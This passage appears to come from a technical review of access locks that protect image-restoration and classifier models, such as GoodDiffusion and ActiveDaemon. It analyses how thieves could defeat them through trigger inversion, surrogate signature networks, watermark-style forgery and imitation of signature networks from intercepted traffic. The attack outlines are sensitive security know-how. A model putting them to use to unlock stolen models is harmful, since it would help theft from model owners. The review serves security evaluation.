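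The thief also does not need the exact signature. *What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) cites evidence from classifiers that patterns different from the planted trigger can activate the same backdoor. It also describes two techniques, GRASP and BELT, that hinder inversion by making a backdoor respond less to patterns close to its trigger. An owner might use them to harden a lock, but the model could then also reject a valid signature altered by compression or resizing.

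A thief needs a different search to find a secret word, because a word cannot be changed by a small amount. *TokenScanner* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) searches for trigger words in LoRAs, which are small files of weight changes that adapt a text-to-image model. It feeds every entry in the model's vocabulary through the changed parts and ranks the entries by how strongly those parts respond. A scan takes 0.4 to 3.4 seconds and does not generate any pictures.

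Across 840 backdoored LoRAs, a trigger word or part of one ranked first in 89.4% of cases and among the top five in 99.4%. Most fragments of the triggers, and many words with similar spelling or meaning, also activated the backdoor.

Liu and Zhang did not test locks, but a similar scan might find the secret phrase that Qin and colleagues added to Stable Diffusion. The original weights are public, so a thief could subtract them from the locked model's weights to isolate the changes. Triggers that appeared more often in training tended to rank higher, which would make a secret phrase used in half of the training prompts easier to find. However, the trial used a method from EvilEdit, which might leave a different trace.

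### Adding noise to defeat the search

*Authority Backdoor*, the classifier lock by Yang and colleagues, includes a defence against this kind of attack. If its 3 by 3 pixel trigger were derived from an authorised user's chip, the pattern would be hard to reproduce on another device, but an attacker who recovers the pattern from the weights does not need the chip.

Yang and colleagues first tried standard inversion. On their locked CIFAR-10 classifier, Neural Cleanse restored accuracy only to 31.10%, and a later method, PixelBackdoor, to 34.77%. Both methods look for a pattern that sends every picture to one label, but this lock's trigger sends each picture to its correct label.

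They then designed an adaptive attack for someone who knows that the model has a lock but not what the trigger looks like or where it goes. The attacker optimises a pattern Δ and a mask m, which determines how strongly the pattern replaces each pixel:

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ Δ

The search minimises the classifier's error on correctly labelled pictures, plus a penalty on the total size of the mask. This worked much better, reaching 94.26% accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly above the 94.13% for the real trigger. The text reports 91.84% accuracy for one recovered trigger whose mask values added up to only 3.71, although the real pattern covered nine pixels.

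In response, Yang and colleagues applied randomised smoothing. They trained the classifier on pictures with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. A smoothed classifier makes many noisy copies of each input, classifies them all, and returns the most common label. They wanted the network to respond to a noisy version of the trigger, so that a small, clean pattern would no longer unlock it.

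In the paper's introduction, the attack's accuracy after smoothing is 9.25%, against 9.47% with no trigger, so the recovered trigger gave no benefit. The detailed results for the same type of network on CIFAR-10, 14.18% and 14.34%, lead to the same conclusion. But it is unclear how hard the attacker tried. Yang and colleagues write that "the same adaptive trigger" stopped working on the smoothed models. If they reused a trigger found on the unsmoothed model, they did not test an attacker who repeats the search on the smoothed one.

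### What the certificate covers

Smoothing also comes with a mathematical guarantee, which is why Yang and colleagues call their lock certifiable. For each input, the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change as long as the total change to the picture is smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here p is a lower bound on the share of noisy copies that receive the winning label, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel differences. With σ = 0.9 and p = 0.99, the radius R is 0.9 × 2.33, or about 2.1. It falls to about 1.2 when p = 0.9 and to zero when p = 0.5.

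Any attack that stays within this radius leaves a wrong answer wrong. The guarantee doesn't cover larger changes, and the real trigger must be one of them whenever it turns a wrong answer into the right one. For example, changing each of the 27 values in a 3 by 3 pattern in three colours by 0.5 gives a Euclidean distance of about 2.6, outside a radius of 2.1. The certificate therefore rules out smaller shortcuts, but not an attack that recovers the real trigger or another pattern of similar size.

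Yang and colleagues state that the lock is provably robust if the attacker's change is smaller than the radius, but they report no measured radii, so readers cannot tell whether the recovered triggers met this condition. Their evidence that the lock resists the adaptive attack is therefore experimental.

The defence considerably reduced accuracy for authorised users. The table shows accuracy in per cent for some of the tested combinations. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 are two sizes of a standard classifier, ViT is a newer design, and Tiny ImageNet is a collection of small photographs in many classes.

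| Network and pictures | Real trigger, no smoothing | Recovered trigger, no smoothing | Real trigger, smoothed | Recovered trigger, smoothed | No trigger, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.13 | 94.26 | 78.48 | 14.18 | 14.34 |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 98.55 | 97.62 | 62.75 | 14.24 | 14.64 |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 85.20 | 86.15 | 60.88 | 28.10 | 31.95 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 53.03 | 14.10 | 18.52 | 12.86 | 12.18 |
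| ResNet-50, Tiny ImageNet | 57.19 | 47.53 | 15.59 | 10.84 | 6.08 |

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the error rate for authorised users rose from about 6% to 22%. On Tiny ImageNet with ResNet-18, the attack mostly failed even without smoothing. Adding smoothing barely reduced the attacker's accuracy but cut authorised users' accuracy by about two thirds, leaving them only six percentage points ahead of people with no trigger. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off as a limitation, though elsewhere they call the loss "modest".

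### Could smoothing protect an image generator?

Yang and colleagues tested smoothing only on classifiers, and *GoodDiffusion* does not use it. Applying it to an image generator would require a different way of combining outputs, because generated pictures can't be put to a majority vote as a classifier's labels can, and averaging them would blur them. The guarantee would also have to change, for instance to one that the output stays close to the warning image after any small change to the input.

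Noise might also harm a restoration model's output more than a classifier's, because a classifier can recognise a horse in a grainy photograph, while a deblurring model needs the faint detail that noise hides. The owner would have to add enough noise to disrupt the thief's search without ruining paying customers' pictures.

The search works because one pattern unlocks every input, so Qin and colleagues instead tried to avoid using a single pattern. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models* (2024) had already argued that triggers computed for each sample can evade defences that look for a universal one. To get past the signature network in *GoodDiffusion*, a thief has to imitate a function, not just find a fixed pattern.

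## Do signatures that change with each input hold up?

GoodDiffusion's main design computes a new signature for every picture, an idea that attackers had already used against classifiers. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020), a generator network makes a separate trigger for each image, and that trigger does not work on other images. *DISTIL* (2025) still describes such triggers as a complication for defenders, and the owner of a lock wants changing signatures to cause a thief the same difficulty.

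### The signature network

Qin and colleagues add a second neural network, g, which takes the plain input picture x and produces a signature of the same size:

k(x) = g(x)

The customer sends x to the owner, receives k(x), and blends the two before running the restoration model:

signed input = 0.9 · x + 0.1 · k(x)

The signature network and the restoration model train together on the same even mix of signed and plain inputs as the static version. The error on signed inputs depends on both networks, so training adjusts them together to produce and detect the signature. Plain inputs bypass the signature network, so they update only the restoration model.

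The resulting signatures resemble the input pictures in structure and texture, so they vary from picture to picture, but the training objective does not require them to. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* warns that, without such a requirement, a trigger generator can come to produce similar triggers, or even the same one, for all images, and adds a "diversity loss" to prevent this. GoodDiffusion has no such term, and Qin and colleagues do not measure how similar the signatures of different pictures are.

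### What a constant can match

The one-pixel example shows why this matters. Suppose that half of the inputs now need +0.2 to unlock the model and the other half need −0.2. If the thief adds the same number N to every input, the average squared error is

½(N − 0.2)² + ½(N + 0.2)² = N² + 0.04

This is smallest at N = 0, which means adding nothing. Every input is still 0.2 away from what it needs, so even the best constant does not open the lock for either half.

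The result depends on the even split. If nine inputs in ten needed +0.2, the best constant would be 0.16, only 0.04 short for most pictures. With the real lock, a picture x needs the change

d(x) = 0.1 · (k(x) − x)

and for any constant pattern N,

average of ‖N − d(x)‖² = ‖N − d̄‖² + average of ‖d(x) − d̄‖²

where d̄ is the average change. A thief can reduce the first term to zero by setting N to d̄, but cannot reduce the second term with a constant. The lock therefore resists a constant only as far as the changes differ between pictures. Face photographs share a layout, so their changes may have a good deal in common.

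A function that computes the signature from the input does not have this limit. For example, if bright pixels need +0.2 and dark ones need −0.2, a rule that checks whether each pixel is bright or dark opens the lock every time. Such a function exists for the real lock, because the owner's signature network is one. Security therefore depends on how hard that network is to imitate, and the training does nothing to make imitation hard, unlike the design of a cryptographic signature.

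The slides for the conference talk *Proactive Copyright Protection for Diffusion Bridge Models via Learnable Sample-specific Signatures* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contain, under the label "security intuition", the limited claim that no input-independent perturbation can replace all the signatures. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that the design "prevents a surrogate from transferring across inputs". The paper's theorem covers only static signatures, so the case for input-dependent ones depends on experiments.

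### Refusals and picture quality

Qin and colleagues tested the lock on CelebA faces and on ImageNet, a much more varied collection of photographs. They used four bridge models: I2SB, two versions of DDBM that add noise in different ways, and DBIM, a relative of DDBM that needs fewer steps. They tested each model on three tasks per dataset, for a total of 24 combinations.

Plain requests almost never succeeded. The abuse rate was zero in 23 of the 24 combinations and 0.06% in the other, which was deblurring faces with DBIM. The error rate for signed requests never exceeded 0.31%. These rates are all consistent with a test set of 1,600 pictures, in which 0.06% would be one picture. If none of 1,600 requests succeeded, the true abuse rate could still be as high as about 0.2%.

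The lock reduced quality for authorised users in every combination. The table gives the FID without the lock and then with a valid signature.

| Pictures | Bridge model | Enlarging | Inpainting | Deblurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | DDBM-VP | 12.68 → 16.22 | 23.92 → 34.32 | 5.43 → 9.49 |
| | DDBM-VE | 13.42 → 28.64 | 28.46 → 31.20 | 11.14 → 22.01 |
| | I2SB | 22.05 → 28.25 | 17.39 → 18.51 | 28.78 → 29.94 |
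| | DBIM | 7.88 → 13.91 | 13.50 → 29.16 | 0.88 → 6.34 |
| ImageNet | DDBM-VP | 29.55 → 36.04 | 22.28 → 34.81 | 4.82 → 5.70 |
| | DDBM-VE | 26.73 → 34.50 | 27.53 → 37.03 | 8.53 → 17.67 |
| | I2SB | 28.22 → 31.62 | 14.13 → 15.23 | 29.71 → 42.47 |
| | DBIM | 33.56 → 43.41 | 22.91 → 47.45 | 3.31 → 6.45 |

I2SB lost little quality when filling in missing parts of images, but DBIM did badly at the same task. On ImageNet, DBIM's FID more than doubled and its PSNR fell from 22.18 to 20.32 decibels, which means about 50% more squared error. Qin and colleagues call the loss on CelebA "slight", which describes some rows of the table much better than others. The FID at least doubled in five of the 24 combinations.

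PSNR fell by 0.1 to 7.4 decibels. The largest drop was for DDBM-VP, which went from 43.99 to 36.63 decibels when deblurring faces. That raises the typical pixel error from about 1.6 to 3.8 brightness levels out of 255, a change few people would notice.

Changing the signature with each input can make authorised pictures worse or better than a fixed signature does, depending on the task. On CelebA with I2SB, it lowered their PSNR by a further 0.2 decibels for enlarging and 1.8 for deblurring, but raised it by 2.7 for inpainting.

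### How strong the signature has to be

The factor 0.9 in the blend, which Qin and colleagues call γ, sets how much of the original picture remains after signing. They varied γ on the face-enlarging task with I2SB.

| γ | Abuse rate | Error rate | FID | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lock | – | – | 22.05 | 32.48 |
| 0.99 | 15.88% | 8.44% | 32.93 | 28.38 |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0.25% | 28.25 | 30.72 |
| 0.7 | 0% | 0% | 33.65 | 27.18 |
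| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 37.24 | 25.66 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 42.91 | 23.41 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 57.38 | 19.61 |

When the signature made up only 1% of the input, the model often confused signed and plain inputs, so it accepted some unauthorised users and refused some authorised ones. Stronger signatures removed the confusion but also replaced more of the original picture. Of the six values, 0.9 gave the best pictures.

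These abuse rates again come from plain requests. Qin and colleagues did not repeat their forgery attacks at other signature strengths, so the table does not show whether a stronger signature would also be harder to forge.

Signing requires little computing power from the owner. Each picture takes about 13 milliseconds, so one RTX 3090, the consumer graphics card used in the tests, could sign more than six million pictures a day. The signing network used 4.4 gigabytes of the card's memory, compared with 7.4 to 11 for the restoration models.

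### A constant surrogate opens the lock part of the way

Qin and colleagues tested the new design against a thief by repeating the attack that had defeated the static signature, with the same bridge model, data and number of iterations.

| Task | Abuse rate, surrogate | FID: none | FID: surrogate | FID: valid | PSNR: none | PSNR: surrogate | PSNR: valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarging | 0% | 378.82 | 261.87 | 28.25 | 5.86 | 18.28 | 30.72 |
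| Inpainting | 0% | 375.54 | 240.34 | 18.51 | 5.88 | 14.77 | 24.39 |
| Deblurring | 0.04% | 380.99 | 125.08 | 29.94 | 5.86 | 20.52 | 28.87 |

Here "none" means a plain request and "valid" means the owner's signature. Judged by the abuse rate, the attack failed almost completely.

But the pictures came much closer to the originals, especially in deblurring, where the surrogate raised the PSNR by 14.7 decibels. The typical pixel error there fell from about 130 brightness levels to 24, compared with about 9 for a key holder's pictures.

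The averages also limit how many of the thief's results can have been plain warning images. The abuse threshold appeared to be no higher than 23.6 decibels. If it was the same for all tasks, nearly every deblurring result scored below 23.6. In that case, because the deblurring results averaged 20.5 and a plain warning scores 5.9, at most about 17% of them were plain warnings. The same calculation gives a limit of about 30% for enlarging and 50% for inpainting.

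When attacked, the model mostly returned spoiled pictures instead of its warning. Qin and colleagues had criticised PCDiff for relying on this same kind of degradation.

The spoiled pictures may have been useless to the thief. A mildly blurred photograph can easily score more than 20.5 decibels against its sharp original, so the thief's restored picture may have been worse than the blurry input. Qin and colleagues do not report the scores of the untouched inputs, which would settle the question. A restoration model is worth stealing only if it improves pictures, so a threshold based on the input's own score would have been more informative than a fixed one.

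The partial success matters more for the lock's security than these particular pictures do. It suggests that the model's response changes gradually as the input changes, which a search by gradient descent depends on.

It is unclear why the attack partly succeeded. It may have found the part of the signal that all the signatures share. Alternatively, the surrogate, which began as strong random noise, may have pushed the inputs away from anything the model had learned to refuse. A control with random noise and no optimisation would have distinguished between these explanations, but the paper reports none.

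The starting noise also makes the recovered pattern hard to interpret. Qin and colleagues describe the pattern as unstructured and take this as a sign that no universal signature was found. But leftover starting noise would also look unstructured, and if the 100 iterations were single steps, the optimiser had few steps in which to remove it. However, the same procedure recovered the static patch clearly enough to see.

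### Why did the surrogate network fail?

Qin and colleagues also tried the more natural attack, which is to train a replacement for the signature network. They froze the locked I2SB model, started a new network g′ from random weights, and blended its output into each picture in the usual way:

forged input = 0.9 · x + 0.1 · g′(x)

They then trained g′ for 200 steps on batches of 256 pairs, using the restoration error as the training signal. The thief had originals to compare against but had never seen a signed input.

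The attack failed on face enlarging, where every result counted as a warning image. The FID was 376.91 and the PSNR was 6.04 decibels, nearly the same as for a request with no signature.

Qin and colleagues suggest that the model returns the warning unless an input is close enough to the signed ones, which would give the surrogate network no guidance on how to adjust. The results for the constant surrogate fit this threshold explanation poorly, because they include many pictures partway between the warning and a normal image.

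A comparison of the two attacks also shows that the network's failure was at least partly a failure of training. If g′ produced x + 10N for each picture x, where N is the constant surrogate, the forged input would be

0.9 · x + 0.1 · (x + 10N) = x + N

which is what the constant attack used. A network free to produce such values could therefore have done at least as well as the constant, with 18.28 decibels on the same task. It reached only 6.04. If the designers restricted the range of g′, it may have been unable to copy N, but then the attack gave the network less freedom than the constant had. In neither case does the result show that a network cannot learn to forge signatures.

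The training was also short, at 200 steps compared with 3,000 for the owner's two networks. Based on the published timings, and assuming that computing the gradients takes twice as long as running the networks, 200 steps would take roughly three hours on one RTX 3090. The full 3,000 would take about two days, which almost anyone willing to steal a model could manage.

### Failed attacks on other models

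Gradient attacks have often failed against weak targets. One cause is gradient masking, in which the gradients are uninformative even though a successful input exists. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that protect a classifier by compressing and rebuilding each picture. One did well against attacks that used its own gradients, but its accuracy collapsed when attackers took gradients from a stand-in network or worked without access to the defence. The threshold proposed by Qin and colleagues, if real, would be a form of gradient masking, and their paper includes no attack designed to get round it.

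Research on classifiers offers a closer precedent. In *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried to recover input-dependent triggers, including those of *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*. In 50 trials on CIFAR-10, their method identified the attacker's chosen label 100% of the time. Five earlier methods identified it 16 to 24% of the time, not far above the 10% expected from guessing.

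The program first learns a mask m that selects the internal features the classifier needs for ordinary pictures. The classifier should be right when it uses only the selected features and wrong when it uses only the rest. The program then trains a generator to make a small change to any picture that keeps the selected features the same and alters the others as much as possible. The defenders needed only 5% of the clean training pictures and about a minute of training.

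The generator's success depended on separating features into two kinds. When Xu and colleagues trained it without this separation, its success rate against the same backdoor fell to 22%. The generator was equally able to produce the right triggers in both cases, but it found them only when the training objective guided it towards them.

Like the failed version, the surrogate network in GoodDiffusion had enough capacity but perhaps the wrong objective. The comparison is limited because these backdoors send every triggered picture to a single label, whereas a lock has to produce a different correct restoration for each input. Identifying the attacker's label is also much easier than producing a usable picture. Xu and colleagues' method may not work on bridge models, but their result shows that making a trigger depend on the input does not by itself prevent recovery.

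It is also unclear how closely a forged signature must match a valid one. *Lilith* (2026), a study of classifier backdoors that respond to triggers unlike those used in training, cites earlier evidence that a trigger need not be reproduced exactly. It adds that researchers do not yet understand well when a backdoor will respond to a broader range of patterns.

### Attacks that nobody has reported

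The evidence for input-dependent signatures consists of these two experiments, both run by the lock's designers on one bridge model and one collection of faces. The designers tested the surrogate network only on the enlarging task. The paper reports no repeated runs, though a thief could start from many random points and keep the best outcome.

In *Beyond User-Side Defenses*, Kang, Park and Ahn (2026) study a related problem, protecting pictures against attackers who retrain an openly released model. They argue that resistance has to be assessed for a stated attack and a stated computing budget, a standard that is suitable here too. Their defence outlasted the 20 rounds of retraining in their test, where simpler ones had failed after one, and they call this "a delay on a single consumer GPU, not security". By the same standard, GoodDiffusion has resisted 100 iterations of one attack and 200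 steps of another.

No outside group appears to have published a replication of GoodDiffusion, or an attack on it, between its release in the summer of 2026 and early December. Shi and colleagues list robustness against adaptive attacks among the field's open problems. The lack of published breaks is little evidence of the lock's strength, since few people may have tried to break it.

Several attacks remain untested. The simplest are to run the existing attacks for longer or to replace the single constant with a small set of constants. In the one-pixel example with an even split, a thief who tries both +0.2 and −0.2 on every input and keeps the better picture gets a correct result every time. Whether a small set would cover real signatures depends on how they vary, which Qin and colleagues did not measure.

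A thief could also optimise a separate pattern for each picture. The argument against constant patterns then does not apply, because no single pattern has to suit all inputs. Sun and Kolter (2023), in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, did something similar with classifiers. They started from one clean image and searched for a change that led to the attacker's label, using a smoothed version of the classifier because its gradients were more useful. On ImageNet classifiers, the recovered patterns activated the backdoor almost every time.

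A thief using a restoration model does not have the sharp original of a new picture to compare results against, since that is what they want the model to produce. They can still check a candidate result by shrinking or blurring it, which should give back the input if the restoration is correct but not if the model returned a warning image. The method would be slow, because each picture would need its own search, possibly through many denoising steps. It might suit someone with a few valuable photographs but not someone running a commercial service.

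Because the signature fades during generation, a thief might also try skipping the early steps, when it matters most. The thief could make a rough restoration with free software, mix it with the input and some noise to imitate a half-finished picture, and have the locked model complete the remaining steps. The model might then process the picture as if it had started with a valid signature. Success would depend on how good the rough restoration had to be, and the thief gains only if the locked model improves on it.

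The surrogate network's biggest handicap was having no signed inputs to learn from. An intruder on the customer's server may be able to collect some, because every authorised request passes through that server.

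## What happens when a valid signal leaks or is copied?

An attacker who obtains a valid signal doesn't have to work it out from the model. The damage depends on what leaks and on whether the lock uses one fixed signal or a new one for each input.

| What the attacker has | Lock with a fixed signal | Lock with input-dependent signatures |
|---|---|---|
| The secret itself | Opens every request | Opens every request, if the secret is the signature network |
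| One signed input | Can be replayed, and may reveal the signal | Can be replayed, but only for that picture |
| A signature moved to another picture | Works there too | Failed in tests of one classifier lock |
| Many inputs with their signatures | Adds little | Might be enough to imitate the signature network |

### Shared keys and replayed requests

Fixed keys are easy to pass on because they are small. PCDiff's key is 16 bytes, and a 3,072-bit noise mask is 384 bytes. A dishonest customer could post either one online, and the locked model would work for anyone who used that key. The owner could put a new key in future copies of the model, but existing copies would still accept the old one.

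In a replay attack, the attacker resubmits a captured request unchanged. A stolen model keeps no record of past requests, so it can't reject one for being old. Replaying a signed photograph to a restoration model only restores the same photograph again, which is of little use unless the attacker wants that particular picture. A captured text prompt does more damage because it reveals the secret phrase. GoodDiffusion's static patch is just as exposed, because subtracting the unsigned picture from the signed one leaves the patch.

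### Lifting a mark from one picture to another

Research on watermarks offers the most evidence about copying. Kutter and colleagues described the basic copy attack in 2000. The attacker smooths a marked picture with a noise filter, treats whatever the filter removed as an estimate of the mark, and adds it to another picture. A detector may then accept the second picture as marked.

With more marked pictures, the attacker can average them. Yang, Ci and colleagues (2024), in *Steganalysis on Digital Watermarking*, estimated a mark δ from n marked pictures and n unmarked ones:

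δ ≈ average of marked pictures − average of unmarked pictures

The contents of the pictures blur into a similar grey in both averages and largely cancel out, but a mark that is the same in every picture remains. The unmarked pictures don't have to be the originals of the marked ones; the researchers also used unrelated photographs.

In a test of ten image watermarks, subtracting the estimated mark defeated or badly weakened the five that depended little on a picture's content, but detection stayed above 95% for those that adapted to the content. The attack could also forge Tree-Ring, which puts a pattern of rings in the starting noise. Adding the estimated mark to clean pictures completely deceived its detector.

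*Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (2025) also reports that averaging could forge CIN and MBRS, two watermarks that barely depend on the picture, but not Video Seal, which depends on it heavily.

These results apply directly to a static signature. Suppose an intruder finds 100 signed pictures but none of the plain versions. The intruder could estimate the patch by subtracting the average of 100 other photographs from the average of the signed pictures. If pixel values run from −1 to 1 and typically vary by 0.5 between photographs, the estimate would have a typical error of 0.5 × √(2/100), or about 0.07. The patch that Qin and colleagues tested had a standard deviation of 1, so this would be a close copy, and the intruder wouldn't need the model's weights to make it.

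When signatures depend on the input, averaging gives only the average change that signing makes to a picture. This average is a constant, and the constant that Qin and colleagues found by optimisation almost never produced a good picture.

### Forging a mark from one picture

Some watermarks resist averaging but not a more elaborate attack. Semantic watermarks, such as Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading, put a pattern in the starting noise, so the mark affects details like the arrangement of objects. To check a picture, the provider runs its diffusion model backwards and looks for the pattern in the recovered noise. The designers assumed nobody could forge the mark without the provider's model.

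Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models*, showed that a different, public model is often good enough. Their attacker takes one marked picture and runs Stable Diffusion 2.1 backwards to estimate its starting noise n. The attacker then chooses another picture, with latent z, and looks for a small change δ that minimises

‖ B(z + δ) − n ‖

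where B is the backwards run. Decoding z + δ gives a picture that looks much like the chosen one but carries the other picture's mark. The researchers also used the estimated noise to generate entirely new marked pictures from a prompt of their choice.

The table shows how often the provider's detector accepted the forgeries after 150 optimisation steps, compared with an averaging attack that used 5,000 marked pictures.

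| Provider's model | Gaussian Shading, one picture | Tree-Ring, one picture | Gaussian Shading, averaging | Tree-Ring, averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, anime version | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| SDXL | 100% | 99% | 0% | 100% |
| PixArt-Σ | 96% | 84% | 0% | 93% |
| FLUX.1 | 95% | 23% | 0% | 90% |

Gaussian Shading can also identify the user who generated a picture. In these tests, it attributed the forgeries to the innocent user among 100,000 users as often as it detected its watermark in them. But the forgeries scored only about 20 decibels for similarity to the original pictures, so the changes could be visible. Müller and colleagues reduced this problem by protecting faces and text from the changes.

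Later work confirms the weakness. *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks* (2026) reports that the same attack, using one leaked picture, produced forgeries that passed the checks for several existing watermarks almost every time, and it proposes a more resistant design. *SemBind* (2026) ties the mark to the picture's meaning to stop attackers from moving it to a picture of something else. *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (2026) derives a minimum level of distortion for forgeries made without access to the provider's model.

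### Does watermark forgery carry over to locks?

A watermark proves where a picture came from, whereas an authorising signal gives access to a model. The model itself checks the signal, so a thief who has the weights can test forgeries privately and as often as they like. Limits on forgers who lack the provider's model don't apply to this thief.

Signed inputs are harder to collect than watermarked pictures, because users publish the pictures, while a signed input normally stays between the customer and the owner. A forged signature also must not damage the input much, because the model has to restore a picture from it. Müller and colleagues' forgeries changed images heavily, and an input changed that much might not be worth restoring.

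Their method doesn't transfer directly to GoodDiffusion, because GoodDiffusion's signatures are in the input picture, not the starting noise. But it shows that a signal can be forgeable even if it depends on its picture. Gaussian Shading withstood averaging over 5,000 pictures, but was later forged by an attack that used only one.

The simplest test of a lock with input-dependent signatures is to copy a valid signature from one picture to another. Qin and colleagues state that a stolen signature won't work on other inputs, but they tested only surrogates that they optimised or trained, not real signatures on the wrong pictures.

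### What an intruder could learn on the customer's server

Qin and colleagues argue that GoodDiffusion's lock still works after a break-in at a customer's server, because the owner runs the signature service on separate infrastructure. They compare this arrangement to the security principle of separation of duties and to commercial services that manage cryptographic keys.

The separation keeps the signature network out of the thief's reach, but not the signatures. The server that runs the model also handles each plain picture x and its signature k(x), so an intruder could find both in logs or temporary files, or record them as they pass through memory. Even if the server kept only the plain and signed pictures, the intruder could recover the signature by reversing the blend:

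k(x) = 10 · (signed input) − 9 · x

Saving the signed picture in whole brightness levels would introduce an error of up to half a level, which this formula would increase to up to five levels. But the thief would multiply the signature by 0.1 again when using it, so the error would hardly matter.

With enough pairs, the thief could train a network g′ to imitate the signature network directly by minimising

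average of ‖ g′(x) − k(x) ‖²

Learning from captured pairs is much easier than the problem Qin and colleagues gave their surrogate network, which had only the locked model's errors to learn from. They wrote that the model's behaviour is hard to learn "without the supervision of the signature service", and captured pairs would provide that supervision. The locked model would not be used in training, so it wouldn't matter if its errors gave little guidance.

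Qin and colleagues did not test this attack, but several features of the design suggest it could work. The signature network is a standard type of image-to-image network, and its signatures resemble the input pictures. The blend also shrinks the thief's mistakes, since an error of 20 brightness levels in the imitation changes the final input by only two. However, nobody has measured how accurate a forged signature has to be.

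The thief might not need many days of captured traffic either. A thief who can use the customer's credentials could get the owner's service to sign 10,000 pictures in about two minutes of computing time on the researchers' hardware. The owner could limit how many signatures each customer may request and watch for unusual pictures, and the customer could avoid storing signatures. These precautions would slow the thief down, but a busy customer's ordinary requests might eventually supply enough examples.

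### Hiding a user's name in each request

An owner with many customers also wants to know whose access has leaked. *ActiveDaemon* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier lock that hides the user's identity in a "token", a signature that depends on the input.

Each user has an eight-character name. The program turns it into 64 bits and adds 63 error-correcting bits, making 127 in total. An encoder network produces faint noise that depends on both these bits and the picture being signed. A decoder network can read the name back from the signed picture. The researchers trained the classifier to give correct labels for pictures with tokens and wrong labels for plain ones.

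The table shows the classifier's accuracy in per cent. The ImageNet tests used 400 classes, so guessing would score 0.25%.

| Pictures | No lock | Valid token | No token | Token from another picture | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.41 | 92.36 | 11.30 | 12.54 | 10.73 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.79 | 72.91 | 2.33 | 1.87 | 1.24 |
| ImageNet | 76.73 | 75.39 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

The lock lowered accuracy for authorised users by about one percentage point, and moving a token to another picture gave essentially no benefit. (The main ImageNet results imply that accuracy without a token was 1.91%, not 0.24%, but that is still very low.) Having part of a valid token didn't help much either. With up to 60% of the token's pixels, accuracy stayed at or below roughly 24% on CIFAR-10, 5% on CIFAR-100 and 0.4% on ImageNet.

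An attacker who optimised a token against the model got higher accuracy, up to 47.66% on ImageNet. This is almost two thirds of the accuracy a valid token gives, though Ren and colleagues describe the model as still unworkable.

Another experiment raises a more serious doubt. An encoder trained on CIFAR-100 produced tokens that gave 74.28% accuracy on the ImageNet classifier, only 1.25 points less than tokens from an encoder trained on ImageNet. Ren and colleagues present this as an advantage, because an owner can reuse one encoder for different models. But from their description, they appear to have used both encoders with the same finished classifier. If so, the result is evidence that a separately trained encoder can stand in for the owner's, and an outsider could perhaps train one with the published code and open the lock without stealing anything. If they instead retrained the classifier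 for each encoder, the result doesn't show whether an outsider could forge tokens.

### How many users can one lock tell apart?

Ren and colleagues calculate that eight-character names made from 26 letters and ten digits allow for 36⁸ users, or about 2.8 trillion. They compare this with two earlier locks, which could handle one user and 252 users. But 36⁸ is the number of possible names, and they report results for only 18. For those 18, accuracy was at most 1.92 points below the unlocked classifier's, and the decoder read at least 98.5% of the bits correctly. At 98.5%, about two of the 127 bits are wrong, and the error-correcting code can repair up to ten.

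The names identify users but do not control access. Ren and colleagues trained the classifier on tokens made from random names so that new customers could join without retraining. The classifier should therefore accept any name, including an invented one or another customer's. An attacker with the encoder could frame a customer by using that customer's name, much as Müller and colleagues did with forged watermarks.

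The provider's server decodes the name in each request and looks it up in a database, so the provider can remove a user by deleting their name. This works while the provider runs the classifier. A thief who runs a stolen copy can skip the lookup, so deleting a name has no effect on that copy.

Ren and colleagues also suggest giving the encoder to authorised users. In a licence case like GoodDiffusion's, this would put the secret on the same machine as the model, so an intruder could copy both and sign any number of pictures. For customers with weak hardware, they propose running the encoder on the server instead, which would also be safer. They leave leaks by former staff and legitimate users to future work.

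Xue, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *SSAT*, combine access control and tracing in a similar way. Authorised users pass each picture through a network that adds a trigger that depends on the picture and a fingerprint that identifies the user. The locked classifier was 97.67% accurate with the trigger and 1.00% without it, and they traced the user correctly in every test on ImageNet and a collection of faces. They report that the lock also withstood reverse engineering, an adaptive attack and JPEG compression. But if users run the network themselves, the network can leak along with the model.

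### Tracing and revoking access

An owner can trace a stolen copy more reliably by giving each customer a slightly different model. In *The Stable Signature*, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) fine-tune an image generator's decoder so that every picture it makes contains a hidden 48-bit number. Preparing a copy takes about a minute on one graphics card. Because the mark comes from the weights, a thief can't avoid it by sending requests under a different name.

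Based on tests with 1,000 marked models, the researchers estimated that they could identify the right customer out of 100,000 from 98% of unmodified pictures. This fell to 40% when pictures were cropped, brightened and compressed, but three such pictures would be enough to identify the customer about 80% of the time. Like other watermarks, the mark doesn't stop the copy from working.

GoodDiffusion makes revocation simpler, because the owner can stop signing a customer's pictures. This affects every copy that relies on that customer's access, including stolen ones. But a thief who has imitated the signature network can sign pictures without the owner. If several customers use the same model and signature network, one imitation would unlock all their copies. Replacing the signature network wouldn't help with copies already stolen, since the old model would still accept the old signatures.

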